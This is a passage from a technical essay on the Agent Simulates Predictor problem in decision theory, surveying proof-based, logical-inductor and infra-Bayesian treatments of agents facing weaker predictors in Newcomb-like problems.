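            if provable("agent() == action implies world() == payoff"):
                return action
    return 2
```

The predictor looks for a proof of `agent() == 1` or of `agent() == 2` and fills or empties the box depending on which it finds. If it finds neither, it leaves the box empty.

In the first model, the predictor searches PA for proofs of any length, while the agent searches ZFC only for proofs up to a certain length. The agent therefore always halts, and ZFC has a short proof that it does, so the lemma applies to the agent.

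Suppose that the agent one-boxes. By the lemma, PA proves that it does. PA is sound, so PA doesn't also prove that it two-boxes. The predictor finds the proof of one-boxing and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. Now suppose that the agent two-boxes. PA doesn't prove that it one-boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. ZFC can carry out both arguments in a few steps. If the agent's length limit isn't too small, it finds both of these:

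- `agent() == 1` ⇒ `world() == 1000000`
- `agent() == 2` ⇒ `world() == 1000`

We still need to check that the agent doesn't first find another proof it would act on. Suppose it found a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. It would immediately take both boxes, the predictor would find a PA proof of this and empty the box, and the payoff would be $1,000. ZFC can verify all of this, so it would prove two different payoffs for the same action and be inconsistent. A proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 or that two-boxing pays $1,000,000 would also make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the first proof the agent finds is that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It one-boxes and gets the $1,000,000, because the predictor has filled the box.

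The agent never simulated its predictor, and couldn't have within its length limit. Its search would cover any PA proof of `agent() == 1` well under that limit, but an agent of this kind can't find a proof of its own decision before it acts. The proof that the predictor eventually finds must therefore be too long for the agent to find. The agent proves that the forecast will match its action without proving what the forecast is.

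### The agent with more computing power

The second model swaps the two systems. Now the predictor searches ZFC up to a length limit, and the agent searches PA without any limit. The agent needs a halting oracle, because it has to know that no proof exists for one payoff before it moves to the next. The predictor is now the program that provably halts, so by the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that `predictor()` returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1.

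The predictor can use this to work out what the agent will do. There are two cases.

If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that it does, by a proof that writes out the predictor's search. PA then proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, which is the first payoff the agent looks for. The agent can't find a proof that one-boxing pays that much. If it did, it would one-box and get only $1,000,000, so PA would have proved something false. The agent therefore takes both boxes.

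If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that too, so two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. PA proves no higher payoff for either action, since the agent would act on such a theorem and make it false. So again the agent takes both boxes.

The argument is short, and ZFC can carry out every step, including those that rely on PA's soundness. So the predictor finds a proof of `agent() == 2` well within its limit and leaves the box empty. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The predictor's short proof corresponds to the general understanding that Drescher gave his predictor. It didn't simulate the agent, which would have been hopeless because the agent's search has no limit.

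| | Agent has stronger axioms | Agent has more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC, up to a length limit | PA, without limit |
| Predictor searches | PA, without limit | ZFC, up to a length limit |
| Proven payoff for one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Proven payoff for two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| What the agent does | takes one box | takes both boxes |
| What it gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

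### Why the results differ

The forecast is correct in both models, so the predictor's accuracy can't explain the difference. In the first model, the agent can prove what the forecast would be for each of its actions but can't prove what the forecast is. This meets Nesov's 2012 criterion for control, which requires conditional predictions without an unconditional one. In the second model, the agent has an unconditional prediction because it has derived `predictor() == 2` from the predictor's code. This remains a theorem whether the agent then assumes that it one-boxes or that it two-boxes. According to Nesov, the trouble with ASP is that the agent predicts the same decision by the predictor under either hypothetical action, so it has only one possible content of the box to consider. The weak predictor can't stop a stronger agent from predicting it.

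The second agent has lost control of the box by finding out too much about it. The updateless treatment of transparent boxes doesn't help here. Under UDT, an agent disregards its observations when it evaluates policies, but the function `agent()` takes no input, so this agent has no observations to disregard. It learned about the box by proving theorems, which is also how it works out the consequences of its actions, and UDT gives it no way to disregard a calculation.

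A much simpler program would do better. If `agent()` consisted of the single line `return 1`, the second predictor would need only a few steps of ZFC to prove what it returns, and the program would get $1,000,000. (By Nesov's 2011 sentence, though, it still wouldn't control the box.)

The example lends some support to a complaint in the discussion of *Example decision theory problem*. A commenter there wanted to separate strategies, which specify what an agent does for each observation, from decision theories, which are methods for producing strategies. On this view, the predictor in a properly posed problem responds only to the agent's strategy. LaVictoire's first predictor meets this standard. It has no limit on proof length, so it finds the output of any program that halts, and two programs with the same output get the same payoff. His second predictor doesn't meet it, because it would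 leave the box empty for a program that one-boxes after such a long and disorderly calculation that no short proof of its output exists. The second problem therefore rewards being easy to predict as well as one-boxing. This is hardly a reason to dismiss ASP, since any predictor with limited resources will predict some agents better than others. The agent that fails in LaVictoire's model was also predictable and took both boxes, so it didn't fail because the predictor misjudged it.

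The results also don't depend on pairing a length limit with a halting oracle. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives both parties oracles, one stronger than the other. It starts from Π1 statements, which state that every natural number has a certain property, where a computer can check the property for any given number. "PA is consistent" is one, because it means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. "This program never halts" is another. Adding all the true Π1 statements to PA as axioms gives PA+Π1, which is in effect PA with a halting oracle. An oracle that can tell what PA+Π1 proves is one level higher, because it is a halting oracle for programs that may themselves consult a halting oracle.

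ZFC can't settle every Π1 statement, but it can prove that PA+Π1 is sound. It can also prove that PA+Π1 settles every combination of Π1 statements formed with "and", "or" and "not", because each Π1 statement in the combination is either true and therefore an axiom, or false and therefore has a counterexample that PA can check. This gives a new version of the lemma, and both results follow as before. When the agent has a halting oracle for ZFC and the predictor has the second-level oracle for PA+Π1, the agent one-boxes and gets the million. When they swap oracles, the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000.

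### Whether the agent is right to two-box

Perhaps the agent in the second model isn't making a mistake. A commenter on LaVictoire's models observed that the agent's proof system doesn't establish that the predictor's proof system is consistent, either in those models or in Slepnev's version. An inconsistent system could prove a false forecast. If the agent has no assurance that the forecast is right and has worked out that the box is empty, taking both boxes looks sensible. The agent would then be in the same position as Neal's philosophy student, who can also work out that her box is empty.

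The same commenter wasn't satisfied with this defence. The agent's system proves "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $0" but not "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000", although both are true because the agent never one-boxes. If the agent's only problem were that it didn't know how the forecast relates to its action, we might expect its system to prove neither statement. If the system could prove that the agent doesn't one-box, it would prove both. It proves only the first because the simulation fixes the content of the box before the agent considers its actions.

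The second-level version weakens the defence further. "ZFC is consistent" is a Π1 statement, so if it is true, it is an axiom of PA+Π1. The agent in that version therefore has the assurance that the commenter found missing, but it still takes both boxes. It lacks a guarantee that ZFC's conclusions about the agent are true, which ZFC's consistency doesn't provide.

Adding this guarantee as an axiom wouldn't help the agent. Suppose it assumes that `predictor()` and `agent()` return the same number, and its simulation shows a forecast of two-boxing. It can then prove that it two-boxes. Assuming that it one-boxes now leads to a contradiction, so from that assumption it can prove anything, including a payoff of $1,001,000. It therefore one-boxes, which makes the new axiom false. If the simulation shows a forecast of one-boxing, the agent two-boxes for the same reason. Before it acts, an agent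 with this search procedure can know either what the forecast is or that it is right, but not both. The successful agent in the first model knows only that the forecast is right.

There is a related worry about fairness. In Slepnev's version the predictor has an axiom about the agent's consistency, and the agent has no corresponding axiom about the predictor's. It would be natural to even things up by giving each party an axiom about the other. As a comment on *Example decision theory problem* points out, both systems would then be inconsistent. Call them S and T. If S were inconsistent, T could check the contradiction and prove that S is inconsistent, which conflicts with T's axiom, so T would be inconsistent too. S can follow this argument, and S has an axiom saying that T is consistent. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent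 system. (PA+Π1 escapes this argument because the theorem, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states it, concerns axiomatizable theories, roughly those whose axioms a computer can list, and no computer can list all the true Π1 statements.)

According to the comment, taking the axiom away from the predictor doesn't work either, because a consistent predictor could then no longer prove what the agent does. So Slepnev's problem needs an imbalance of this kind. The writer of one reply said people should stop arguing about assumptions and explore what follows from them, and admitted to taking a long time to understand Newcomb's problem because of a habit of denying its premises. Accepting the assumptions seems reasonable in a thought experiment, but it leaves open how often real agents and predictors are unequal in just this way.

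### Controlling a stronger oracle

In LaVictoire's first model, an agent controls a predictor that has far more computing power than the agent does. The model is relevant to a puzzle from Will Newsome, who imagined an agent that influences Chaitin's constant. That puzzle prompted Nesov's 2011 remark about control.

The constant is the sum of 2^(−n) over all programs that halt, where n is the program's length in bits. An agent whose program is 1,000 bits long therefore adds 2^(−1000) by halting and nothing by running forever. Anyone who knew the first 1,000 binary digits of the constant could decide which programs of up to 1,000 bits halt. They would run all programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that stop. Once the total reached the number those digits give, any program of up to 1,000 bits that was still running would never halt. So the constant contains a halting oracle,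 and the agent controls part of the oracle's output by halting or running forever.

The same seemed to hold for every higher level of oracle, since the answers at each level depend partly on those below. Newsome wondered whether an agent's own oracle should screen the agent off from the higher ones.

Paul Christiano saw no problem with an agent controlling a higher oracle than its own, and another commenter explained why. A program making a decision controls some mathematical facts, including its own return value, and an oracle that answers every question about programs has to answer questions about this one. If the agent returns 1, every oracle that can answer the question, however powerful, will report that it returns 1. The agent needs no special power for this, just as a person needs no special power over a historian to affect what an accurate biography will say. Newsome mostly accepted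 the answer. He still felt that something was wrong with controlling a higher oracle, but suspected that doing so strategically would take computing powers outside the theory's intended scope.

In the second-level version of LaVictoire's first model, the agent has a first-level oracle and the predictor has a second-level one. The agent gets the million by controlling what the stronger oracle reports about it, but it controls very little else. A program might know that halting would add 2^(−1000) to Chaitin's constant, but it can't work out what most of the digits would then be, because they depend on countless other programs. So it can't choose to halt in order to make a particular digit a 1. By Nesov's standard, most of the constant's dependence on the agent gives the agent no control.

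Someone who replied to Newsome found it unsurprising that each level influences the levels above it, but found downward influence confusing. In LaVictoire's second model, influence would have to run downward, because the agent has a stronger oracle than the predictor, and in that case the agent fails to control the forecast.

### Whether agents can be ranked by size

In a later forum exchange, someone tried to prove that of any two agents, one must be big enough to predict the other, and the other must be too small to predict it back. The argument was that if the smaller agent could also predict the bigger one perfectly, each would have to predict the other's predictions of its own predictions, and so on without end.

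Nesov answered that the proof works only if one of the agents diagonalizes against the other. The halting problem has this form. No program can correctly predict for every program whether it halts, because one can always write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. But people can and often do prove that a specific program halts. If neither agent tries to defeat the other's predictions, they may be able to predict each other.

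Nesov also argued that there is no endless regress, because an agent can reason about another agent without running it. For example, a Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program, and neither is the bigger one. This shows only that two programs can each produce a complete description of the other, which is less than prediction. LaVictoire's second model is better evidence, because the agent correctly predicts the predictor by simulating it, while the predictor correctly predicts the agent by a short proof.

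An agent can diagonalize without being the bigger of the two. An agent that follows the chicken rule even diagonalizes against itself. The other party also needn't end up with a false prediction. Nesov noted in 2012 that if a predictor's conclusions are correct by construction, an agent that would contradict any prediction it found makes that prediction impossible, so the predictor may never reach it.

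The other participant conceded the point and said he hadn't meant to establish a strict order among agents. Some agents can still be compared by strength. A second-level oracle, for example, can answer every question that a first-level oracle can, and more. But being stronger in this sense doesn't determine who can predict whom, because even a very large agent doesn't contain all the reasoning that others could do about it, and a weaker party can choose which facts about the agent to reason about.

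## How a powerful agent can stay predictable to a weaker predictor

In ASP, an agent misses out on the million because it can simulate its predictor. A commenter asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than some limit leads to only $1,000. In principle the agent could then ignore the longer proofs, but the existing versions of UDT didn't allow for this. In later proposals, the agent either decides before working out the forecast or settles in advance how it will use the forecast.

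### A diagonal step against the predictor

Nesov's proposal from 2012 specifies both programs. The predictor spends its limited time looking for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and forecasts two-boxing if it finds none. The agent begins by looking for a proof that the predictor fills the box. If it finds one within M steps, it takes both boxes:

```
def predictor():
    if proof_within(K, "agent() == 1"):
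        return 1
    return 2

def agent():
    if proof_within(M, "predictor() == 1"):
        return 2
    # otherwise take the action with the best proven payoff
```

Here K is the maximum number of steps the predictor can run. The agent's first two lines are a diagonal step, like the chicken rule, but a proof about the predictor's decision triggers them instead of a proof about the agent's own. If the agent proved within M steps that the predictor fills the box, it would two-box. But the predictor fills the box only after proving that the agent one-boxes, so one of the two proof systems would have proved something false. If both are sound, the agent never finds such a proof in its first M steps.

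The diagonal step rules out only the unconditional prediction. If the agent can still prove what the predictor does given each action, it meets Nesov's 2012 criterion for control.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply predict that the agent two-boxes. Nesov answered that the predictor is supposed to fill the box without the agent inferring this within M steps. Wei Dai said that neither he nor Slepnev understood the answer. If the predictor fills the box, writing out its whole computation proves that it does, and an agent that searches all proofs up to a certain length must eventually find that proof. Dai didn't see how the diagonal step could prevent this without also making the predictor leave the box empty.

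Nesov replied that the agent finds the conditional proof and acts on it long before it could have finished simulating the predictor. Suppose the predictor's search takes a million steps and the agent could run for a trillion. If M is 10,000 and the agent finds its conditional proofs soon afterwards, it decides long before it could have followed the predictor's million steps. Deciding so quickly may also make the agent simple enough for the predictor to predict.

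This answers the objection, but only if the conditional proofs exist and are short. The proof for two-boxing is easy if the agent can rely on the predictor's soundness, because a sound predictor can't have proved that a two-boxing agent one-boxes. The proof for one-boxing is harder. It has to show that the predictor would find a proof of one-boxing within K steps, which depends on how the agent reasons. One commenter suggested that a short self-referential proof using Löb's theorem might resolve this circularity, but gave only a sketch. Nesov listed the formal analysis as an open problem, including a proof that the agent one-boxes and that the predictor expects it to.

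The diagonal step also guards against only one of the two possible forecasts. If the predictor's search fails and the agent keeps going until it can prove that the box is empty, the rule doesn't stop it from taking both boxes, and the result is the same as in ASP.

Dai raised another difficulty, which he thought might be fatal. The agent's code mentions `predictor()` by name, but he asked how an agent in an unfamiliar world would know which parts of that world to make unpredictable. Nesov replied that he wasn't proposing a complete decision algorithm. He suggested that perhaps the agent should make all sorts of facts unpredictable, provided it can still predict them conditionally. That would give it control over as many events as possible, including its opponents' decisions.

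It isn't clear how an agent would apply this to facts in general. Two-boxing could invalidate the proof that the box is full because this predictor fills the box only for one-boxers. If the predictor had instead filled it based on a coin toss, the agent could prove that the box was full, take both boxes and collect $1,001,000 without invalidating the proof. So the agent would first need to know which facts depend on its decision, which is much of what it was trying to find out.

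Another participant in the discussion proposed an agent that could know the forecast in advance. It searches the world's code for function calls that it can prove equal to `agent()`, replaces them all with a variable, tries each action as the variable's value, and takes the action with the best result. If it could prove that `predictor()` equals `agent()`, it would one-box even if it had already simulated the predictor. A reply pointed out that this amounts to looking for any formula that gives the payoff in terms of the action, and that many formulas do. The agent might first find the formula "the payoff is 1,000, whatever the action". It would then have no reason to prefer one-boxing and might take both boxes, which would make the formula correct.

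### A predictor that runs the agent for N steps

If the agent decides within a few thousand steps, a predictor with a million steps can run the agent and see what it does, without a clever proof. Slepnev, who credited much of the work to Dai, studied this case as the limited predictor problem. The predictor runs the agent's program for N steps. If the program returns an action in that time, the predictor forecasts that action. Otherwise, it assumes that the agent will take both boxes.

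The agent now has to take one box before the deadline. It can do this if it has a halting oracle and the predictor can run the agent's code, including the oracle calls. The oracle answers immediately, so the agent's running time is short and has a provable bound. If that bound is below N, the oracle confirms that the predictor will predict the agent's action correctly, and the agent one-boxes.

Without an oracle the agent has to search for the proof, and Slepnev found that the search itself usually takes too long. He had hoped to write a program that would succeed for every N above some bound. The obstacle is that the predictor's code has to specify N. Suppose N is algorithmically random, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than its binary digits. Then:

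1. Writing N down takes about log₂ N bits, so the predictor's code is at least that long.
2. A proof about the world has to quote the world's code, which includes the predictor, so the proof is longer than log₂ N bits.
3. There are about N strings of log₂ N bits. A search that tries all strings in order of length therefore takes more than N steps to reach the proof.
4. By then the predictor has stopped the simulation and left the opaque box empty.

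If N is around a trillion, for example, its binary form has 40 digits, and there are about a trillion strings of 40 bits. Giving the agent a later deadline doesn't help, because a larger random N takes more bits to write and the proof gets longer too. This kind of number is common, since most large numbers have no short description.

The agent can succeed when N is enormous but has a short definition. Slepnev's program searches for longer and longer proofs and can reason about a bound, g(L), on its own running time, where L is the length of the proof that leads it to one-box. It solves every instance in which N exceeds g(L). With a natural choice of settings, g(L) grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 10^(10^L). The predictor's code therefore has to define N with something like three stacked exponents, or an even more compact notation.

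No real deadline is anywhere near that long. But the negative result depends on the agent searching for proofs by trying every string, which is very inefficient. A person who reads the predictor's code sees immediately that answering quickly matters and that the exact digits of N don't. An agent that searches this selectively might meet an ordinary deadline, but we would then need another way to guarantee that it finds the right proof before a spurious one.

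Slepnev drew the more general conclusion from the problem that a program can control facts about itself other than its output. It can work out the payoff for each combination of output and running time, choose the best one, and then return that output after running for that long. A cleverly written program could decide to waste time, or to run for an even number of clock cycles. The limited predictor problem doesn't require anything so elaborate, because giving the same answer sooner never hurts. But the box's contents still depend on both what the agent chooses and how long it thinks, so an agent that stops early because of this controls the contents through both.

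### Probabilities in place of proofs

Alex Mennen tried to solve ASP with an agent that reasons under logical uncertainty, meaning that it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved or refuted. The agent can then treat it as likely, but not certain, that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent. It calculates each action's expected payoff conditional on taking that action.

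The problem, as a commenter pointed out, is that the agent may treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to inconsistency. If the axioms are inconsistent, the box is full whatever the agent does, and the agent is equally likely to take one box or both. If they are consistent, the forecast is right, and the agent expects to two-box with only some small probability t.

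- If t is 1 in 1,000, two-boxing makes inconsistency about 33% likely, and two-boxing is worth about $335,000.
- If t is 1 in 10 million, two-boxing makes inconsistency about 99.98% likely, and two-boxing is worth about $1,000,800.

One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 in both cases. So an agent that is almost certain it will one-box has a reason to two-box. It reasons that if it did something so improbable, the most likely cause would be that the predictor's axioms had failed.

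Mennen had no proof that his agent avoids this, and he came to consider the problem more serious than he had first thought. The agent would behave sensibly only if it didn't trust itself too much, and he expected this to have terrible consequences in problems that require a sequence of decisions. An agent that can't rely on its own later choices can hardly carry out a plan. He wanted to replace the conditional expectation with something closer to a counterfactual, but he had no precise definition for it.

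### Choosing a policy early

An agent could treat the results of long calculations the way UDT treats observations, and choose a policy for responding to them before they arrive. Dai was working on something similar in 2011. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he describes two UDT agents that play the prisoner's dilemma once. Both know that the first has to decide within 10^100 steps, while the second has too many steps to express with ordinary exponents. As the second agent works out the consequences of cooperating and defecting, it is likely to stumble on a proof that simulates the first. Dai called this the problem of unintentional simulation, and UDT2 was his answer to it. He later said he thought UDT2 did better on ASP than his previous theory but was less elegant than he had hoped.

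Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a precise version of the idea. It uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them as it computes. The program works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. No trader with limited computing time can exploit these prices indefinitely. The agent decides in three stages:

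1. It runs the inductor for a small number of stages, f(n).
2. It uses the resulting probabilities to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally it explores by choosing a policy at random.
3. It runs the inductor for the full n stages and lets the chosen policy turn the results into an action.

For example, if f(n) is log₂ n, an agent that can run for a million stages chooses its policy after about 20. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input. It can act on them in the obvious way or disregard some of what they imply.

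The predictor in this version of ASP runs the same kind of inductor for g(n) stages, fewer than the agent's n but enough to work out how the agent chose its policy. It might put the million in the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. When the agent chooses its policy, it doesn't yet know the forecast but can expect it to depend on the policy, so it chooses one that predictably one-boxes. By the time the agent acts, it can see exactly what the predictor has done, but the policy still has it take only one box. Unlike Nesov's agent, which avoids simulating the predictor, Demski's can simulate it and still get the million.

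With the 95% rule, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just above 95%, so that the agent sometimes gets the extra $1,000, which adds almost $50 on average. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point the agent takes off its probability of one-boxing costs it $10,000 and gains it only $10, so it should one-box every time.

Demski's claims are about what happens as n grows without limit. If the agent settles on one-boxing or two-boxing, the predictor eventually forecasts it correctly. There is no guarantee of good results for a particular agent with a particular amount of time. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", but says it handles more problems at once than any other he knows. It also handles the choice between $5 and $10, because the agent sometimes explores and so learns what taking the $10 yields.

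Paul Christiano thought the proposal seemed very close to UDT2. Demski replied that his version is precisely defined, unlike Dai's, and that changing f adjusts how updateless the agent is. He didn't expect his version to solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong.

### How early to choose

In ASP, the agent must choose its policy after its beliefs become reasonably sensible but before it works out the forecast. Demski offers no principled way to find this moment.

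One of his examples shows that it may already have passed when the agent starts. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it some arbitrary goal. The builder then reads its code and switches it on only if he can predict that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but planting them is a smaller loss to it than never existing. If the agent chooses its policy before it has worked out whether it exists, it chooses to plant. But if it starts with axioms about itself or with sensory data, it can immediately infer that it exists, and then it has no reason to plant them.

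In the version of counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi, the agent eventually pays if working out the digit takes more computation than the agent has done by stage f(n). If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays when the digit is easier to work out, but it has cruder beliefs for longer. Demski sees this as a trade-off, because an agent that pays when the calculation is easy has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

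Tsvi Benson-Tilsen explains in *Open problem* why the timing can give an agent and its later self different goals. Before the agent knows a logical fact, it has to care about possible worlds in which the fact is false. Once it knows the fact, it may stop caring about those worlds. In ASP, the early agent wants to one-box to influence the forecast, but the later agent knows the forecast and would rather have the extra $1,000.

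Deferring to the early agent forever can also be costly. Demski's later essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes the predictor from counterfactual mugging returning a week later to ask for money again, based on the same coin toss. The agent still uses a prior that gives heads and tails equal chances, so it calculates that it should pay again. If the stake is $5 and the predictor returns every week, the agent pays $260 a year because of a coin that it knows landed tails.

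Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for muggings and ASP problems at the very beginning and immediately decide how to handle any it finds. Demski answered that the agent's beliefs wouldn't yet be good enough to recognise them. Richard Ngo proposed an extra stage: the agent thinks for f(f(n)) stages about how to use the beliefs it will have at f(n), and only then about the final choice. Martín Soto, who had tried schemes like this with others, agreed that they can help in particular cases. But the first stage then begins with even less knowledge and makes more silly decisions. Soto thinks no general solution is possible, because to know which facts it shouldn't learn before choosing, the agent must either have thought about them already or have started with the right beliefs by luck.

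That seems right, and it limits what we can expect from any formula for f. An agent might still have an f that works well for the problems it usually meets. Demski thinks human intuitions about what to disregard should guide the choice of f. An agent that disregards too much might hand control to beings we don't believe exist, but if it disregards too little, it might miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

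There is also a problem that no choice of f seems to solve. In Troll Bridge, which Demski credits mainly to someone he calls Sam, an agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge. But a troll blows up the bridge if the agent is crossing only because it is exploring, and then the agent gets 0. Demski's proof sketch uses Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose that by stage f(n), the agent's system has proved that crossing yields 0.
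2. The best policy by its early beliefs is then to stay, since staying yields 5. So if the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield 0.
4. The agent's system can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if the statement "crossing yields 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system proves the statement itself.

The agent then stays put except when it explores. A slow-growing f only delays the discovery of this proof. Christiano doubted the argument and suggested considering a trader who starts with 90% of the market's wealth and firmly believes in crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose everything as soon as the system proved that crossing is bad, but he agreed that the proof needed more careful checking. If the proof holds, early policy selection can lead an agent to one-box in ASP but leave it vulnerable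 to a self-fulfilling proof elsewhere.

### Learning from repeated encounters

The proposals so far assume that the agent already knows how the predictor works. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of learning agents, thinks one can't separate how an agent should choose from how it came by its beliefs. In comments under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), she considers an agent that faces Newcomb's problem many times and learns by reinforcement, repeating what has earned it money. It ends up one-boxing because it finds the million when it takes one box. The agent doesn't need to be taught about logical dependence, because it comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear, and that belief is good enough for its purposes.

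Such an agent might also learn to rely on dependences that don't exist. Kosoy tests for this with a problem called XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". A sender can foresee whether the agent's house will have termites and whether the agent will pay if it receives a letter demanding money. The sender mails the letter if exactly one of these is true. Anyone who receives the letter and pays therefore has no termites. But paying doesn't prevent termites, and people who pay receive more letters.

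Her proposed agent uses incomplete models, which predict some features of the world and leave others open. It gives more weight to models that can guarantee a higher payoff. Suppose termites come with probability 1% and cost $100,000. In one model, the probability is 1% whatever the agent does, which guarantees an average loss of no more than $1,000 if the agent never pays. In a rival model, paying prevents termites. But this model doesn't predict whether a letter will come, and the agent can't pay without a letter, so the model can't guarantee a loss smaller than $100,000. The agent therefore learns to refuse to pay, even though its observations never contradict the rival model.

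*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) belongs to the same line of research. It also discusses Newcomb's problem and argues that causal and evidential decision theories both misrepresent the causal structure of the agent's environment. However, its predictor is highly accurate, whereas ASP is difficult because the predictor is weaker than the agent.

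Demski asked Kosoy what her agent would do in a repeated version of ASP. He feared it might never settle on one choice. While it two-boxed, a model in which one-boxing controls the forecast would look attractive, and once it one-boxed, a model in which the forecast is independent of its choice would predict an extra $1,000 from two-boxing. Kosoy answered that it depends on the predictor. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, and will settle on one-boxing. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the agent will settle on two-boxing.

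Demski then supposed that the encounters are so far apart, and the agent so impatient, that $1,000 today matters more to it than a full box next time. If the predictor always forecasts that the agent will repeat its previous choice, this happens when a dollar at the next encounter is worth less to the agent than a tenth of a cent today. For an agent that discounts the future by 10% a year, the encounters would have to be about 66 years apart. Should such an agent take both boxes?

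Kosoy said yes, because the agent prefers a small gain now to a large one later. Demski thought something other than the agent's values had gone wrong. The agent would rather have been one that predictably one-boxes, and it would commit to one-boxing next time if it could. He asked her to imagine that the agent and the predictor both have time to think before the first round. The predictor is a logical inductor with access to the agent's code, so it can learn from similar cases without waiting for the agent to act. If it predicts the first round correctly, a one-boxer gets more money in that round, so the agent's impatience is irrelevant.

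Kosoy objected that one can't assume both that the agent is much stronger than the predictor and that the predictor is likely to be right the first time, because the stronger agent could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to in this problem, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets the first round right. If it learned this by meeting many predictors, it would again learn that one-boxing gets the box filled.

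They were partly describing different predictors. If the forecast depends only on earlier choices, one-boxing today only improves later forecasts, so an agent that cares very little about the future has no reason to do it. Demski accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is fixed or random. If the forecast also responds to how the agent is reasoning now, one-boxing is rewarded in the same round, so discounting the future can't justify two-boxing.

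Demski suggested how an agent might learn to take advantage of this. It could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller, randomly chosen problems, each containing the source code of an agent and a predictor. It would notice that in some of them agents do better when they decide early enough for a slower predictor to follow them. It could then commit to one-boxing while it continued to calculate. If it noticed too late, it would probably do best to take both boxes.

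Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and translated it into her own framework, using the prisoner's dilemma instead of the two boxes. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate it. It succeeds if the agent runs no program that is too computationally demanding for the predictor, and otherwise it may predict defection by default. The agent can learn an incomplete model in which the predictor cooperates whenever the agent cooperates and runs no such programs. This model guarantees the payoff of mutual cooperation, so the agent learns to cooperate. The agent may also learn exactly how its state determines the predictor's output. But that model doesn't predict the state itself, so it guarantees only the payoff of mutual defection, and the agent doesn't act on it.

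Kosoy's setting is close to a repeated version of Slepnev's limited predictor problem. Her agent learns from experience that it should keep its calculations short, whereas Slepnev's has to find a proof of this before the deadline. Learning from experience avoids the problem of exhaustive search, but it takes many rounds, which an agent that meets only one such predictor in its life won't have.

### Whether the problem is fair

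In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong doubts that ASP meets Yudkowsky and Soares's standard of fairness, because the payoff depends partly on how the agent decides. He accepts that life can be unfair in this way, but asks whether we should expect a good decision theory to get the best result in such a problem.

Slepnev agreed that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems, covering single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic (a formal logic of what a system can prove). None of them includes programs without an oracle, and he hadn't found a class of fair problems that does.

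Kosoy illustrated her own doubts by joking that the single line of code `return DEFECT` could be called a predictor, as long as it came with a comment explaining that it defects only because it knows you will. She was half serious, because if you keep weakening a predictor, you eventually get something like this. Demski conceded that some predictors must be so weak that the agent shouldn't care about them.

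An agent can't control `return DEFECT`. The predictor in ASP does respond to some facts about the agent, such as whether a short proof of one-boxing exists, so an agent that can make such a proof exist can benefit. But to an agent that the predictor can't follow at all, the two programs look the same. Nesov leaned towards Kosoy's view that ASP is unfair. He also observed that a predictor that schemed against an agent able to manipulate it would no longer be a predictor, just another agent with its own aims. Perhaps the predictor can only give up, as it does in ASP when it leaves the box empty.

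Jessica Taylor defended the problem's fairness by considering a long series of ASP problems in which the predictor is a logical inductor and both parties know what happened in all the earlier problems. If the agent follows some policy consistently, the predictor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's source code, and only the policy will then matter. This is a good answer for the series as a whole, but the outcome of a single early problem can still depend on how the agent calculates.

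Dai considered a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he regarded ASP as a distillation of bargaining. He also saw no reason why doing well in ASP should make an agent do badly elsewhere, though Leong suspected that it would. Dai answered that if one theory does well in problems like ASP and another does well in the rest, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the appropriate theory. This procedure would itself be a decision theory that does well in both kinds of problem.

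However, an agent also needs computation to work out what kind of problem it faces, and a weak predictor has to be able to follow that computation. An agent that took a billion steps to discover that it was in ASP would discover it too late. Demski's reply to Armstrong applies here too, since an agent that classifies its problem before it has thought much may classify it wrongly. Dai's argument works if ASP problems are easy to recognise, but nobody in the discussion showed that they are.

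Whether a problem is fair also depends on what counts as the agent's behaviour. If that includes finishing in 10,000 steps as well as taking one box, the limited predictor problem is fair, because programs with the same output and running time get the same payoff. In ASP, the payoff depends on whether a short proof exists, and this can differ between two programs with the same output and running time. Human predictors have similar limits. Neal's predictor, who is not omniscient, might measure people's height, weight and head size, and perhaps some details of their brains. She would presumably do better with people who choose by habit than with people whose choice depends on a passing thought.

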